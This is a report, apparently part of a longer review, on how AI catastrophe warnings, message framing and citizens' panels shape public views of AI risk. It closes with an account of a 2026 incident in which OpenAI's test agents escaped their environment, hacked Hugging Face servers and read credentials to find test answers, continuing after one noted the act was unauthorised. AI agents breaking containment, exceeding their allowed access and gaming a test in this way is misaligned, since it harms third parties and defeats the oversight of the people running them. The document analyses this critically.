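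These findings only partly apply to AI. Most of the messages were about health, where people can protect themselves by quitting smoking or wearing sunscreen, but nobody can avoid extinction by changing their own habits. People can vote or write to their representatives, but one letter will almost certainly make no difference on its own, so they also have to believe that enough others will write and that the government could do something if it tried. However, Tannenbaum's team found that fear works better for actions people take once than for those they must repeat, and people can sign a petition quickly and only need to do it once.

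A campaigner could make listeners feel less powerless by pairing the warning with something they can do. "AI could kill everyone" leaves a listener with nothing to do, but adding "and your senator votes on a safety bill on Thursday" gives her a reason to call the senator's office. No experiment seems to have compared extinction warnings with and without such an addition.

The reasons people give for rejecting the warning don't sound much like fear. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with the 2023 extinction statement and 26% disagreed. The most common reason for disagreeing, which 36% of dissenters gave, was that other problems, particularly climate change, mattered more. Witte could reply that people avoiding a frightening thought rarely say so.

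### Jobs and children against extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should stop leading with extinction. They work for the campaign agency Blue State, the policy institute Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI. They all want stronger AI rules, so they have a practical interest in finding out what works and in showing that their own approach does.

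An October 2025 study tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the one most likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition, and the one least likely to. Each message was shown about 3,500 times in total.

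One simple way to score such a test is to take the share of times people picked a message as best and subtract the share of times they picked it as worst. A message picked as best 30% of the time and as worst 20% of the time would score +0.10.

Jobs was the strongest theme. The theme of children also did well, and its three messages performed most consistently. Existential risk came last overall but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, which contradicts the abstract's claim that it was the weakest theme "across all demographics".

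Warnings about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well in the test, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. A warning that AI could help someone build such weapons is also a warning of mass death, so the test is stronger evidence against talking about extinction than against talking about catastrophe.

Three messages are a small sample of what people could say about a theme. Mental health had a low average largely because of one message, in which someone says AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme scored about zero. A better-written message about extinction might also have changed that theme's score.

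The method also only compares the messages with each other. The scores could be the same whether all 18 messages doubled the number of people who signed a petition or none persuaded anyone. And people were predicting what would move them, which they may not know. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

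Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons to expect talk of extinction to fail. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. The researchers admit that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. The first is also doubtful in general. When 21 laboratories tried to reproduce a classic experiment on reminders of death for *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2022), they found little or no effect.

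The third is more plausible, but some people immediately relate extinction to their own lives. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes Molly Kinder reading the warnings of September 2026 a block from where she had just hugged her four-year-old goodbye. Kinder runs an organisation concerned with AI and jobs, so she isn't a typical parent, but she said she "immediately reacted to it as a mother."

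### Why one victim can be more alarming than thousands

Jobs and children may appeal partly because they are easy to picture. In a separate experiment, researchers wrote stories about dangers such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one that used statistics to describe the size of the problem. The researchers gave one story to each of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, and measured their concern about AI before and after.

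Every story raised concern, and stories about a single victim raised it by 0.06 points more on the concern scale. That difference is tiny but unlikely to be due to chance. About two-thirds of it was explained by readers finding the single-victim stories more vivid, and almost none by how controllable the danger seemed.

This is awkward for people who warn of extinction, because extinction has no victims yet. But readers can evidently be gripped by something that hasn't happened. The most compelling story in the experiment was about someone killed by an AI-designed nerve agent, and it was the only one set in a hypothetical future.

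Vividness can also mislead, because the details that make a story more frightening also make it less likely. "An AI helps someone release nerve gas in a particular railway station next spring" is less probable than "AI helps someone commit mass murder", because the first is only one of many ways the second could happen. A speaker can avoid misleading people by saying the story is one example and then giving the general claim.

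### Does a real incident persuade people more than a famous name?

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial as they listened to show their reactions. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports two rounds of these dial tests.

In the first round, the script gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second, the story of the Hugging Face break-in replaced those warnings. Most participants hadn't heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in the first round now seemed plausible.

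Focus groups are small, and Engagious was looking for a script that would win support for safety rules. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the break-in may not fully explain the result. But the result fits an argument Trippenbach and colleagues made nine months earlier. They argued that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, moved the public because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. They thought extinction by AI could not move people in the same way. If they are right, extinction warnings were weak in 2025 partly because people had nothing real to compare the danger with. The break-in gave campaigners a small example, though one far less serious than extinction.

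Engagious tested warnings only from company heads, whom most Americans distrust. People might trust a departing employee more, since he knows the company from the inside and has given up a job to speak. But The Daily Wire, a conservative site, dismissed one, Jacob Coxon, as an entry-level employee who had been at Anthropic for five months at most, though it acknowledged his roughly three years at OpenAI. An independent scientist has less to gain than an executive but may know less about unreleased systems.

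No experiment seems to have given people the same catastrophe warning from an executive, a departing employee and an independent scientist. In a study about AI's environmental impact, it made little difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist. Neither sells AI, so the study didn't test how people would respond to someone who does.

### What does a "10% chance of doom" sound like?

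Estimates like Evan Hubinger's, of more than 10%, are normal among AI researchers and strange to almost everyone else. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), such a figure can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but people outside heard a safety alarm. Axios compares this to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

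The comparison fairly conveys how bad a 10% risk would be, but not where the number comes from. An engineer can estimate the risk of a crash from millions of earlier flights, while Hubinger can only weigh arguments and the behaviour of today's systems. The published estimates also don't all refer to the same thing. Hubinger's is the chance that everyone dies within ten years, while Amodei's 25% is the chance that things go "really, really badly". A listener who hears both as "the odds of doom" will overestimate or misunderstand the disagreement between the two men.

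Researchers don't appear to have tested how people respond to such numbers compared with words like "a serious risk". Research on weather forecasts offers one reason to give numbers. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), volunteers decided whether to salt a town's roads on a series of simulated nights. A computer advised them, and some of its advice to salt turned out to be false alarms. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no clear difference to how far the volunteers followed the advice. Telling them the probability of freezing led them to follow the advice more and make better decisions.

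People who warn of an AI catastrophe will usually look wrong. If the risk is 10% over ten years, spread evenly, there is about a 97% chance that nothing happens in the first three years, so three quiet years are almost no evidence against the estimate. But someone who remembers the warning only as "AI is going to kill us" will think it was wrong. Stating the probability might protect the speaker's reputation, but nobody can build up a track record on extinction the way a weather forecaster can over hundreds of nights.

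So far, repeating the warning hasn't obviously made people tired of it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over AI safety since 2023. His post got more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about a million.

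The numbers don't show that Coxon had a better argument. Lichtenberg points to what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. This can happen with both true and false claims. Coxon was also addressing a public that had turned against data centres earlier in the year and was more willing to hear bad news about AI.

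### Did extinction warnings mobilise anyone in 2026?

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that extinction warnings had produced no sustained movement, and they had reasonable evidence. Online searches for "AI extinction" peaked at a low level when the 2023 statement came out. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news spread of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot.

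The events of autumn 2026 fit their claim less well. Politicians reacted to Coxon within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, on the left, said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that even David Sacks wanted Anthropic's share offering paused until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that in a survey of 1,000 registered voters at the end of September, 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61% thought people would have little or no control over it.

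But opposing something in a survey takes little effort, and the midterm elections in November are a better test of what people would act on. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #85* that even more voters said this of other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. The question also combined AI with data centres, so a voter angry about her electricity bill would count towards the 56%.

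The clearest votes were about data centres, where 40 of 41 local ballot measures went against the industry, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (Brookings, 2026) describes how water, electricity rates and jobs had dominated the argument over data centres in both parties. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures.

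Campaign groups that favour AI safety did well, but what they said about AI may have contributed little to their victories. By Gage's figures, they and their populist allies outspent the industry's side by $44.4 million to $27.9 million, and Democrats won almost everywhere that year.

One Democratic primary in Michigan came close to testing the two approaches against each other. Transformer's *Do voters care about existential AI risks?* profiled Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate who proposed taxes to pay for lost jobs. She also proposed outside reviews of the most advanced models before release, which she said touched on "more of the existential questions". Her rival Abdul El-Sayed concentrated on data centres. El-Sayed narrowly won, according to the Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers*. But the candidates differed in many other ways, and a close result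 in one state can't show which approach works better.

The Seismic team's claim therefore looks about right for voters and too strong for politicians. A warning can have an effect without a mass movement if it frightens a few dozen senators. One autumn isn't enough to show whether they would have listened if the public hadn't already been angry about data centres.

### Say the worst, or start closer to home?

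People who want to prevent an AI catastrophe disagree about how to talk to the public. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute state the worst case plainly. One of them, Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that listeners take their cue from the speaker. He wrote that they are more likely to take extinction seriously if the speaker presents it as an obvious and serious problem than if the speaker seems embarrassed to mention it.

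Plain speaking also lets listeners see what the speaker is asking for. Someone who thinks AI threatens jobs may want retraining programmes, which would do nothing to stop people losing control of a superintelligent system. If campaigners ask for a halt to AI development but talk only about jobs, the request will seem out of proportion. And if people later find out that the campaigners had been worried about extinction, they may feel tricked.

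The obvious risk of a catastrophe warning is that people won't believe it, but there may be worse risks, such as violence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed the rhetoric of "doomers" after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. Lehane has a strong interest in stopping the warnings, and one attack can't show how they affect the millions of people who hear them. Still, a speaker who tells people that everyone will die should also tell them what they can lawfully do about it.

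The other strategy is to start with harms people already care about. The Center for Humane Technology's *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms*, a guide for political campaigns, covers five issues, including job losses and the effects of AI on children. Trippenbach and colleagues explain how this strategy might also help prevent catastrophe. A law prompted by a teenager's death could require companies to test models before release, submit to independent audits, accept liability for harm and protect whistleblowers. Those rules would also apply to a model that could help someone make a weapon.

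They accept that the strategy might fail. Lawmakers could respond with age limits for chatbots, announce that they had dealt with AI, and move on. For the strategy to succeed, someone has to keep pressing for the broader rules after the first ones pass.

The data-centre votes show how a more immediate concern can have large effects on AI. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. That might slow AI development more than any extinction warning has, though most people who voted for restrictions were probably thinking about electricity and water. But the restrictions weren't designed to make AI safer. Companies could build elsewhere, and developers could still be careless while working more slowly.

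Campaigners can combine these approaches. Engagious recommends a script that begins with jobs, children and privacy, moves on to the Hugging Face incident and then future catastrophes, and ends with specific rules, such as government testing and a way to switch off AI in a crisis. Putting the remedies right after the frightening part also gives listeners some sense that they can do something about the danger. Conservatives accepted particular measures more readily than "more regulation" in general.

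In the first round, participants also supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. If that holds for the wider public, campaigners can win support for some safety rules without convincing anyone that AI might kill them. They would still need the catastrophe argument for measures that make sense only if it is true, such as a ban on superintelligence.

### Do warnings bring back the thinking machine?

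Warnings often use words that educators ask teachers to avoid. In Engagious' summary of the Hugging Face incident, the model escapes its test environment, hacks others and engages in deception. After hearing the story, participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot* and *Maximum Overdrive*, a film in which lorries come to life and kill people. The firm thinks the script may have prompted these comparisons because it mentioned science fiction and Hollywood.

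A warning about AI can remind people of a film without making them believe that ChatGPT is alive. Someone who thinks of the computer in *2001*, which kills astronauts to protect its mission, may have understood the warning quite well. She is mistaken only if she concludes that real AI must also be afraid of being switched off, as the film's computer says it is.

It is still unclear whether warnings lead many people to that conclusion, since Hou's evidence on this was inconclusive and Chen's companion video presented AI as a friend, not a threat. Researchers could find out by adding Chen's questions about mental capacities to the end of any experiment on warnings.

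A warning doesn't need human-like language to get attention, as the 2023 statement showed. But many people think that a mind would make AI more dangerous, so campaigners have a reason not to correct that belief, even if they know it is mistaken. They could correct it in one sentence, by saying that a system doesn't have to feel or want anything, in the human sense, to do what they describe. Nobody seems to have tested whether adding that sentence makes a warning less effective.

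## What changes when people discuss AI risk instead of being told about it?

In most experiments on warnings and wording, people read or watched something alone and then filled in a questionnaire. They couldn't ask what a word meant or hear another participant object. Citizens' panels allow both, and several countries have held them on AI since 2023. These panels put the dialogue model into practice, at least when members can change the question as well as answer it.

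### How a citizens' panel works

Belgium's government ran a panel in early 2024, and the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) describes each stage:

1. **Lottery.** The organisers posted 16,200 invitations to randomly chosen addresses, and 1,170 people volunteered. A second draw picked 60 of them, balanced by region, sex, age and education, with extra places for the young. Each received €320, and the organisers provided meals and childcare.
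2. **Learning.** Members tried out AI applications, wrote down their questions and put them to experts.
3. **Small groups.** Over three weekends they discussed themes they had chosen themselves, such as work, health and defence.
4. **Recommendations.** They drafted nine messages to politicians, heard experts criticise them, and voted on the final wording.
5. **Surveys.** They answered the same questionnaire at the start and at the end.

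A *deliberative poll* is similar, but its main product is the survey. Members rate proposals that the organisers have drafted, discuss them, and rate them again, instead of writing recommendations. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes one about chatbots that the technology company Meta held with Stanford University. Members received briefing material with arguments for and against the 38 proposals, talked in small groups, and questioned experts in larger sessions.

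Opinions can also change because of something in the news, so a good deliberative poll surveys a control group of people who don't take part:

effect of taking part = (change among members) − (change in the control group)

For Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, held in October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed rules for algorithms used in workplaces, health care and housing. The control groups had 273 and 67 people, respectively. If participants' worry falls by 0.7 points and the control group's falls by 0.2, taking part accounts for 0.5 points of the fall. Belgium surveyed only its panel, with no control group for comparison.

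About 7% of the Belgians invited by lottery agreed to take part. Balancing these volunteers by age and education doesn't make them typical in their curiosity about AI. Before the first session, they already rated the statement that AI has many useful applications 4.9 out of 5 on average.

### A machine that needs a supervisor

The Belgian organisers chose not to teach members how AI works, because they thought members' expertise was "social and human, not technological". Instead, members saw demonstrations of 15 applications. The next day, experts answered their questions about what AI is, but nobody set out to teach them about next-word prediction. Members evidently wanted more explanation, because they then recommended that everyone learn where an AI system's data comes from and how developers train it.

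They also seemed to combine something like the two messages easily. They wrote that AI in warfare is rational and insensitive to emotion, which might even lead it to stay out of a conflict, but they still insisted that people keep ultimate responsibility. They said that doctors and AI both make mistakes, but that people should make the final medical decision because people can be held accountable.

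By the end, the panel's average worry about AI had fallen from 3.5 to 2.8 out of 5, and their trust in it had risen from 2.6 to 3.8. Agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. They still asked for global agreements on AI, with the landmine treaty as a model, and wanted Europe to be able to force companies to withdraw misused systems. People can therefore worry less and still want strict control. But the questionnaire didn't measure how much control they wanted at the start, so taking part may have weakened or strengthened that wish.

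A Swiss assembly came closer to stating both messages outright. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, brought together 40 people for four days in November 2025. Marcel Salathé, a professor at the centre, explained AI's history, how it works, and the data, computing power and energy it needs. Members ended by urging everyone to "avoid humanizing AI", even though it can imitate some human characteristics, and by calling for limits on its power to make decisions on its own. They called it a "good servant, bad master". (Servants and masters are both human, so the slogan breaks their own rule.)

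*People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a deliberative poll on AI agents held in November 2025 with 503 people in the United States and India. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones, but they became more open to the riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completed it. Requiring approval would restore a check that companies often remove to make agents more useful. The lab introduced agents as systems designed "to reason, plan, and act", so people don't seem to need AI demystified before they will ask for human control.

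### Was catastrophe on the agenda?

These people mostly wanted control over ordinary uses of AI. None of Belgium's nine messages is about extinction, although one member wrote a poem comparing AI to TNT and the splitting of the atom. The poll on agents was about products. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), it asked how people should use agents and where users see the most value.

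The Swiss case is more puzzling, because the organisers had surveyed 734 people beforehand and found that 63% were very or extremely concerned about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable, more than were worried about job losses. But the assembly's five main issues were the role of the state, access and education, work, telling human creations from AI's, and responsible use. Loss of control was not among them. Perhaps the 40 members were less worried than the 734, or perhaps they preferred problems that a Swiss federal office could do something about. American voters who think extinction is likely but put prices first may be making a similar choice.

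Britain's People's Panel on AI met in the same week as the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, so its members were almost certain to encounter the subject of AI risk. HVM's *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023) announced a panel of 12 people, chosen at random by the Sortition Foundation. They followed the AI Fringe (2023), a series of events meant to widen the discussion beyond the Summit's focus on the most advanced AI. Members explored what AI is, then what governments and companies should do about it. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) reports that they also watched recordings of the Summit's closing session.

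*People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) reports that the panel's first recommendation was a global governing body for AI that would include citizens and impartial experts as well as governments. Someone could support this whether they thought AI was a mind or a calculator, and whether they feared extinction or biased hiring, so it is weak evidence of how members weighed the two messages. In a group of 12, one person changing her mind also moves the result by about eight percentage points.

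Other exercises have focused on everyday concerns. In September 2024, 40 people in Liverpool and Cambridge discussed AI in public services with specialists, ai@cam reported. Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* describes how 144 people in 18 small groups judged particular tools for British public services. In 2026, California invited all its residents to contribute online, rather than choosing participants by lottery. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) reports that the themes with the most support were making companies answer for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting safety rules.

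### An evening at Harvard

An event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 did focus on extinction. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of his book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, using objections he had gathered from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. One objection was that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

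Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies kept developing it "largely unimpeded". They could match the before and after answers for 89 of the about 180 people there.

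People gave their estimates by choosing one of seven ranges, and 54 of the 89 stayed in the same range. The mean rose by only 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but those figures are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges, 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median jumps by 20 points if the middle person moves up one range. The estimates also aren't forecasts of what will happen. Someone who expects governments to step in could answer 70% and think the real danger much smaller.

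Newcomers moved most:

| How much people had heard of the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The evidence is thin that the case for extinction impresses people only until they know enough to see its flaws. The 20% of experts who moved down were two people out of ten. None of the ten moved up, but there would be about an 8% chance of that even if each had been as likely to move up as those who had heard a great deal. They also called themselves experts, and on the arguments about extinction, not necessarily on AI. People who have already heard an argument many times also have less reason to change their minds when they hear it again.

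The event is weak evidence about dialogue for more basic reasons. People who spend an evening on a book with that title are unusual, and this audience put the danger at 50% before anyone had spoken. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5% on a similar question that left out the assumption about companies. The sceptical side had no advocate, only a moderator who put its objections to an author ready to answer them. Most of the audience spent the hour listening. A video of the lecture and interview might have had much the same effect, but there was no comparison group to test this.

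Soares and Kestin acknowledge that people who had just heard that AI could kill everyone might have felt pressure to give a higher number, even anonymously, so persuasion may not explain all of the shift.

### Do newcomers follow the briefing?

Newcomers' views shifted in the opposite direction at the poll on chatbots that Meta and Stanford held with 1,545 people in four countries, as well as control groups. Participants became more positive about AI, especially those who had used it least, according to Stanford CDDRL, the centre that houses the polling lab. The two events measured different things, since someone can come to like chatbots and still fear the AI that comes after them. But in both cases, the people with the least experience changed their views most, and they moved towards the hosts' point of view.

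Critics of citizens' juries have some reason to complain that whoever chooses the experts and the briefing chooses the result. Pop Stefanija and Heyman, in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, argue that the way organisers design a jury shapes who can speak and what its members can learn. But *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) cites research finding that elites can't easily manipulate such panels by framing the issue their way. These claims could both be right, because members can spot a slanted argument by questioning the person who makes it but are less likely to notice a subject that nobody has raised.

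Organisers have tried to avoid steering these discussions. For the poll on agents, outside groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology checked the briefing for balance and accuracy, but the poll's partners included Meta, Microsoft and PayPal. Even a balanced briefing on how to use agents leaves out whether companies should build more powerful ones. Belgium's organisers avoided an opening lecture because it would have set a framework for the discussion, but the 15 demonstrations of AI at work also set one.

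In Lausanne, EPFL's influence is hard to separate from members' own opinions. EPFL organised the assembly and supplied its main expert, and the assembly asked for lasting public funding for AI research, naming EPFL as one possible recipient. Members may have wanted this anyway, since 57% of the people surveyed beforehand trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. Members also rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, which shows they didn't feel pushed, but EPFL could still have influenced them without their noticing.

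### Is it the talking that changes minds?

Panel members read, hear experts, meet strangers and argue, so researchers can't tell from surveys before and after which of these changed their opinions. Adding a survey partway through can help. In 2003 the political scientists Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer reported that members of a citizens' jury on the future of a road through Australian rainforest changed their opinions more while learning about the issue than during the formal discussion afterwards. This was one small jury on a local question, and its members also questioned witnesses during the learning stage, so it didn't test the effect of reading alone.

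*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an experiment in which some people reflected on their opinions with an AI's guidance before discussing policies in groups, while others prepared without it. Individual opinions shifted by almost the same amount from start to finish however people prepared (between 0.73 and 0.79 points on average). Since every group held a discussion, the experiment can't show what would have happened without one.

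People became more opposed to one of the policies, facial recognition, by an average of 0.34 points, which counts against the idea that deliberation always makes people warm to AI. The Belgians and the Swiss were considering AI in general, including its uses in medicine, while these people were considering a technology for identifying faces. As with Hou's readers, the kind of AI they had in mind may well have affected their answers.

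Organisers could separate the effect of discussion from that of reading by giving two randomly chosen groups the same briefing and recorded expert answers, then letting only one group meet. They should also survey both groups again some months later. The Belgian and Swiss members filled in their questionnaires at the end of the process, when they had just spent several days getting to know each other, so their new trust in AI might not have lasted.

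### Can discussion reconcile the two messages?

The Swiss assembly is the best evidence that discussion can help people reconcile a demystified view of AI with warnings about it. Forty people heard how AI works, talked for four days, and opposed both treating it as human and letting it decide too much. But nobody had asked them beforehand whether they saw any conflict between those positions, so they may have arrived with both views and written them down together. Many Americans already seem to combine similar views without having sat on a panel. And since the assembly's five issues didn't include losing control of AI, its members never had to decide whether a "servant" without a mind could cause a catastrophe.

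Discussion is less promising as a way to reach agreement on how likely a catastrophe is. At Harvard, people who knew the arguments well and people who barely knew them arrived with similar estimates, but by the end of the evening the newcomers' estimates were higher than the others'. Confidence also rose, most of all among the people who had known least, whose confidence increased by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. That increase is less welcome because they hadn't heard both sides argued equally well.

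*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to the value questions of how much risk a society should bear and for what purpose, but less suited to diagnosing technical problems.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposes an assembly on this kind of question. The assembly would represent the world's population and be independent of AI companies and governments. Landemore and Tang compare the companies to hunters who could catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the others to desert. Each company might slow down if it could trust its rivals to do the same. Landemore and Tang argue that this trust requires a way for the companies to check on each other and a witness they all believe. They add that inspectors invited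 by the companies can't fully reassure a foreign government.

Such an assembly would include only a tiny fraction of the people it spoke for. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* suggests that news coverage could give everyone else the members' reasons as well as their verdict. Belgium's organisers tried this by inviting the press every weekend, but very few journalists came.

If Landemore and Tang's assembly ever meets, it could also be the first real test of whether people can reconcile the two messages by discussing them. The organisers would need to let members question both someone as worried as Evan Hubinger and someone as doubtful as Arvind Narayanan. They would also need to ask members, before and after the discussions, whether AI has a mind and whether people could lose control of it. The most informative answers would come from members who began by thinking that a mindless machine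 can't be dangerous.

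## How can an AI incident be described without mystifying or dismissing it?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Within days, people were calling it a machine rebellion, a routine test that went wrong, or a marketing stunt. They had mostly read the same company statements, so the incident illustrates how a description can mislead even when most of its facts are right.

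### What the agents did, and how long OpenAI took to stop them

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well an AI system can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to see the most its models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and the agents got into other companies' systems mainly because they were looking for answers to the test. Some tasks may have had no solution. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

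The agents did real but limited damage. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored credentials and other secrets in OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with the company's public models or datasets.

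Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, put the number of agents that took part in the break-in at 700. They also used the companies' own disclosures to work out what OpenAI knew and when:

- **26 May:** An OpenAI team saw an agent using the internet without permission. Nobody stopped the work.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert. Staff decided that the test could go on.
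- **5–7 July:** Another alert revealed that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI made some repairs and restarted the tests.
- **10–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was behind it.
- **20 July:** OpenAI confirmed that its own models were responsible, and told the public the next day.
- **23 July:** OpenAI shut down the research models.
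- **29 July:** Staff found one last version still running.

Nine weeks passed between the first sign and the last shutdown. OpenAI has software that checks the text its models write as they work, but didn't run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

Almost everything the public knows about the incident comes from the two companies. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated separately, but they didn't examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how far the agents had got into other systems.

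### Did the agents go rogue?

*Scientific American* published two articles about the break-in on 22 July. In one, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, Cameron (2026) wrote that the agent "ran amok" and "freed itself from confinement". Other outlets went further. In *OpenAI's AI "goes rogue" and hacks Hugging Face*, Cluley (2026) quotes the headline "Humanity is no longer in control of its most awesome creation."

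These writers were right that the agents did something OpenAI didn't intend, and that the company lost control of them for a while. But a word like "confinement" can make readers imagine a prisoner who wants to be free. The agents went outside because the answers might be there. A reader who thinks they wanted freedom will look for the wrong warning signs, such as a chatbot that complains about being shut in. A better sign would be an agent that keeps trying after every permitted method has failed.

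*Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) collects phrases commentators were using by late August, including "civilizations" and "a whole emergent AI society". The comparison has some basis, since the agents did divide up work and argue over tactics. But readers who see "1,200 agents" in the news are likely to picture 1,200 separate minds. Eryk Salvaggio points out in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* that the phrase means one model run 1,200 times. His correction is useful, though copies of one model can still behave differently. Some agents, for example, wrote that the break-in was "clearly unethical" and took no part.

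The other *Scientific American* article rejected the dramatic framing. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Woodward is right that the agents didn't swap their task for one of their own, but a reader could wrongly conclude that OpenAI got what it had asked for. If a school tells a pupil to get full marks and he breaks into the examiner's office to copy the answers, he is pursuing the goal the school gave him, but he isn't being obedient.

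The fact that the agents stuck to their task isn't reassuring either. Another cybersecurity professor, Oli Buckley, had said that the models "didn't develop their own agenda". Haggstrom replied in *Going rogue* by comparing them to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that causes a catastrophe by pursuing the goal of making paperclips too relentlessly. That AI would destroy the world without developing an agenda of its own.

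In August OpenAI published some of the text the agents had written as they worked. One agent had noted "This is arguably unauthorized" before adding "Yet goal solution." This seems at odds with some early accounts, which suggested that the agents had no idea they were doing anything wrong. Fortune (2026), for example, reported in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". Such text isn't a reliable guide to what caused an action, and "knowing" may be the wrong word. Still, the agent had correctly stated the problem and the group carried on anyway, which is more worrying than ignorance because clearer instructions might fix ignorance.

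Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that the word "rogue" is accurate if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it means the model had malicious goals of its own. He also doubted that the system had simply done as it was told, because breaking into someone else's servers was clearly not an acceptable way to pass the test.

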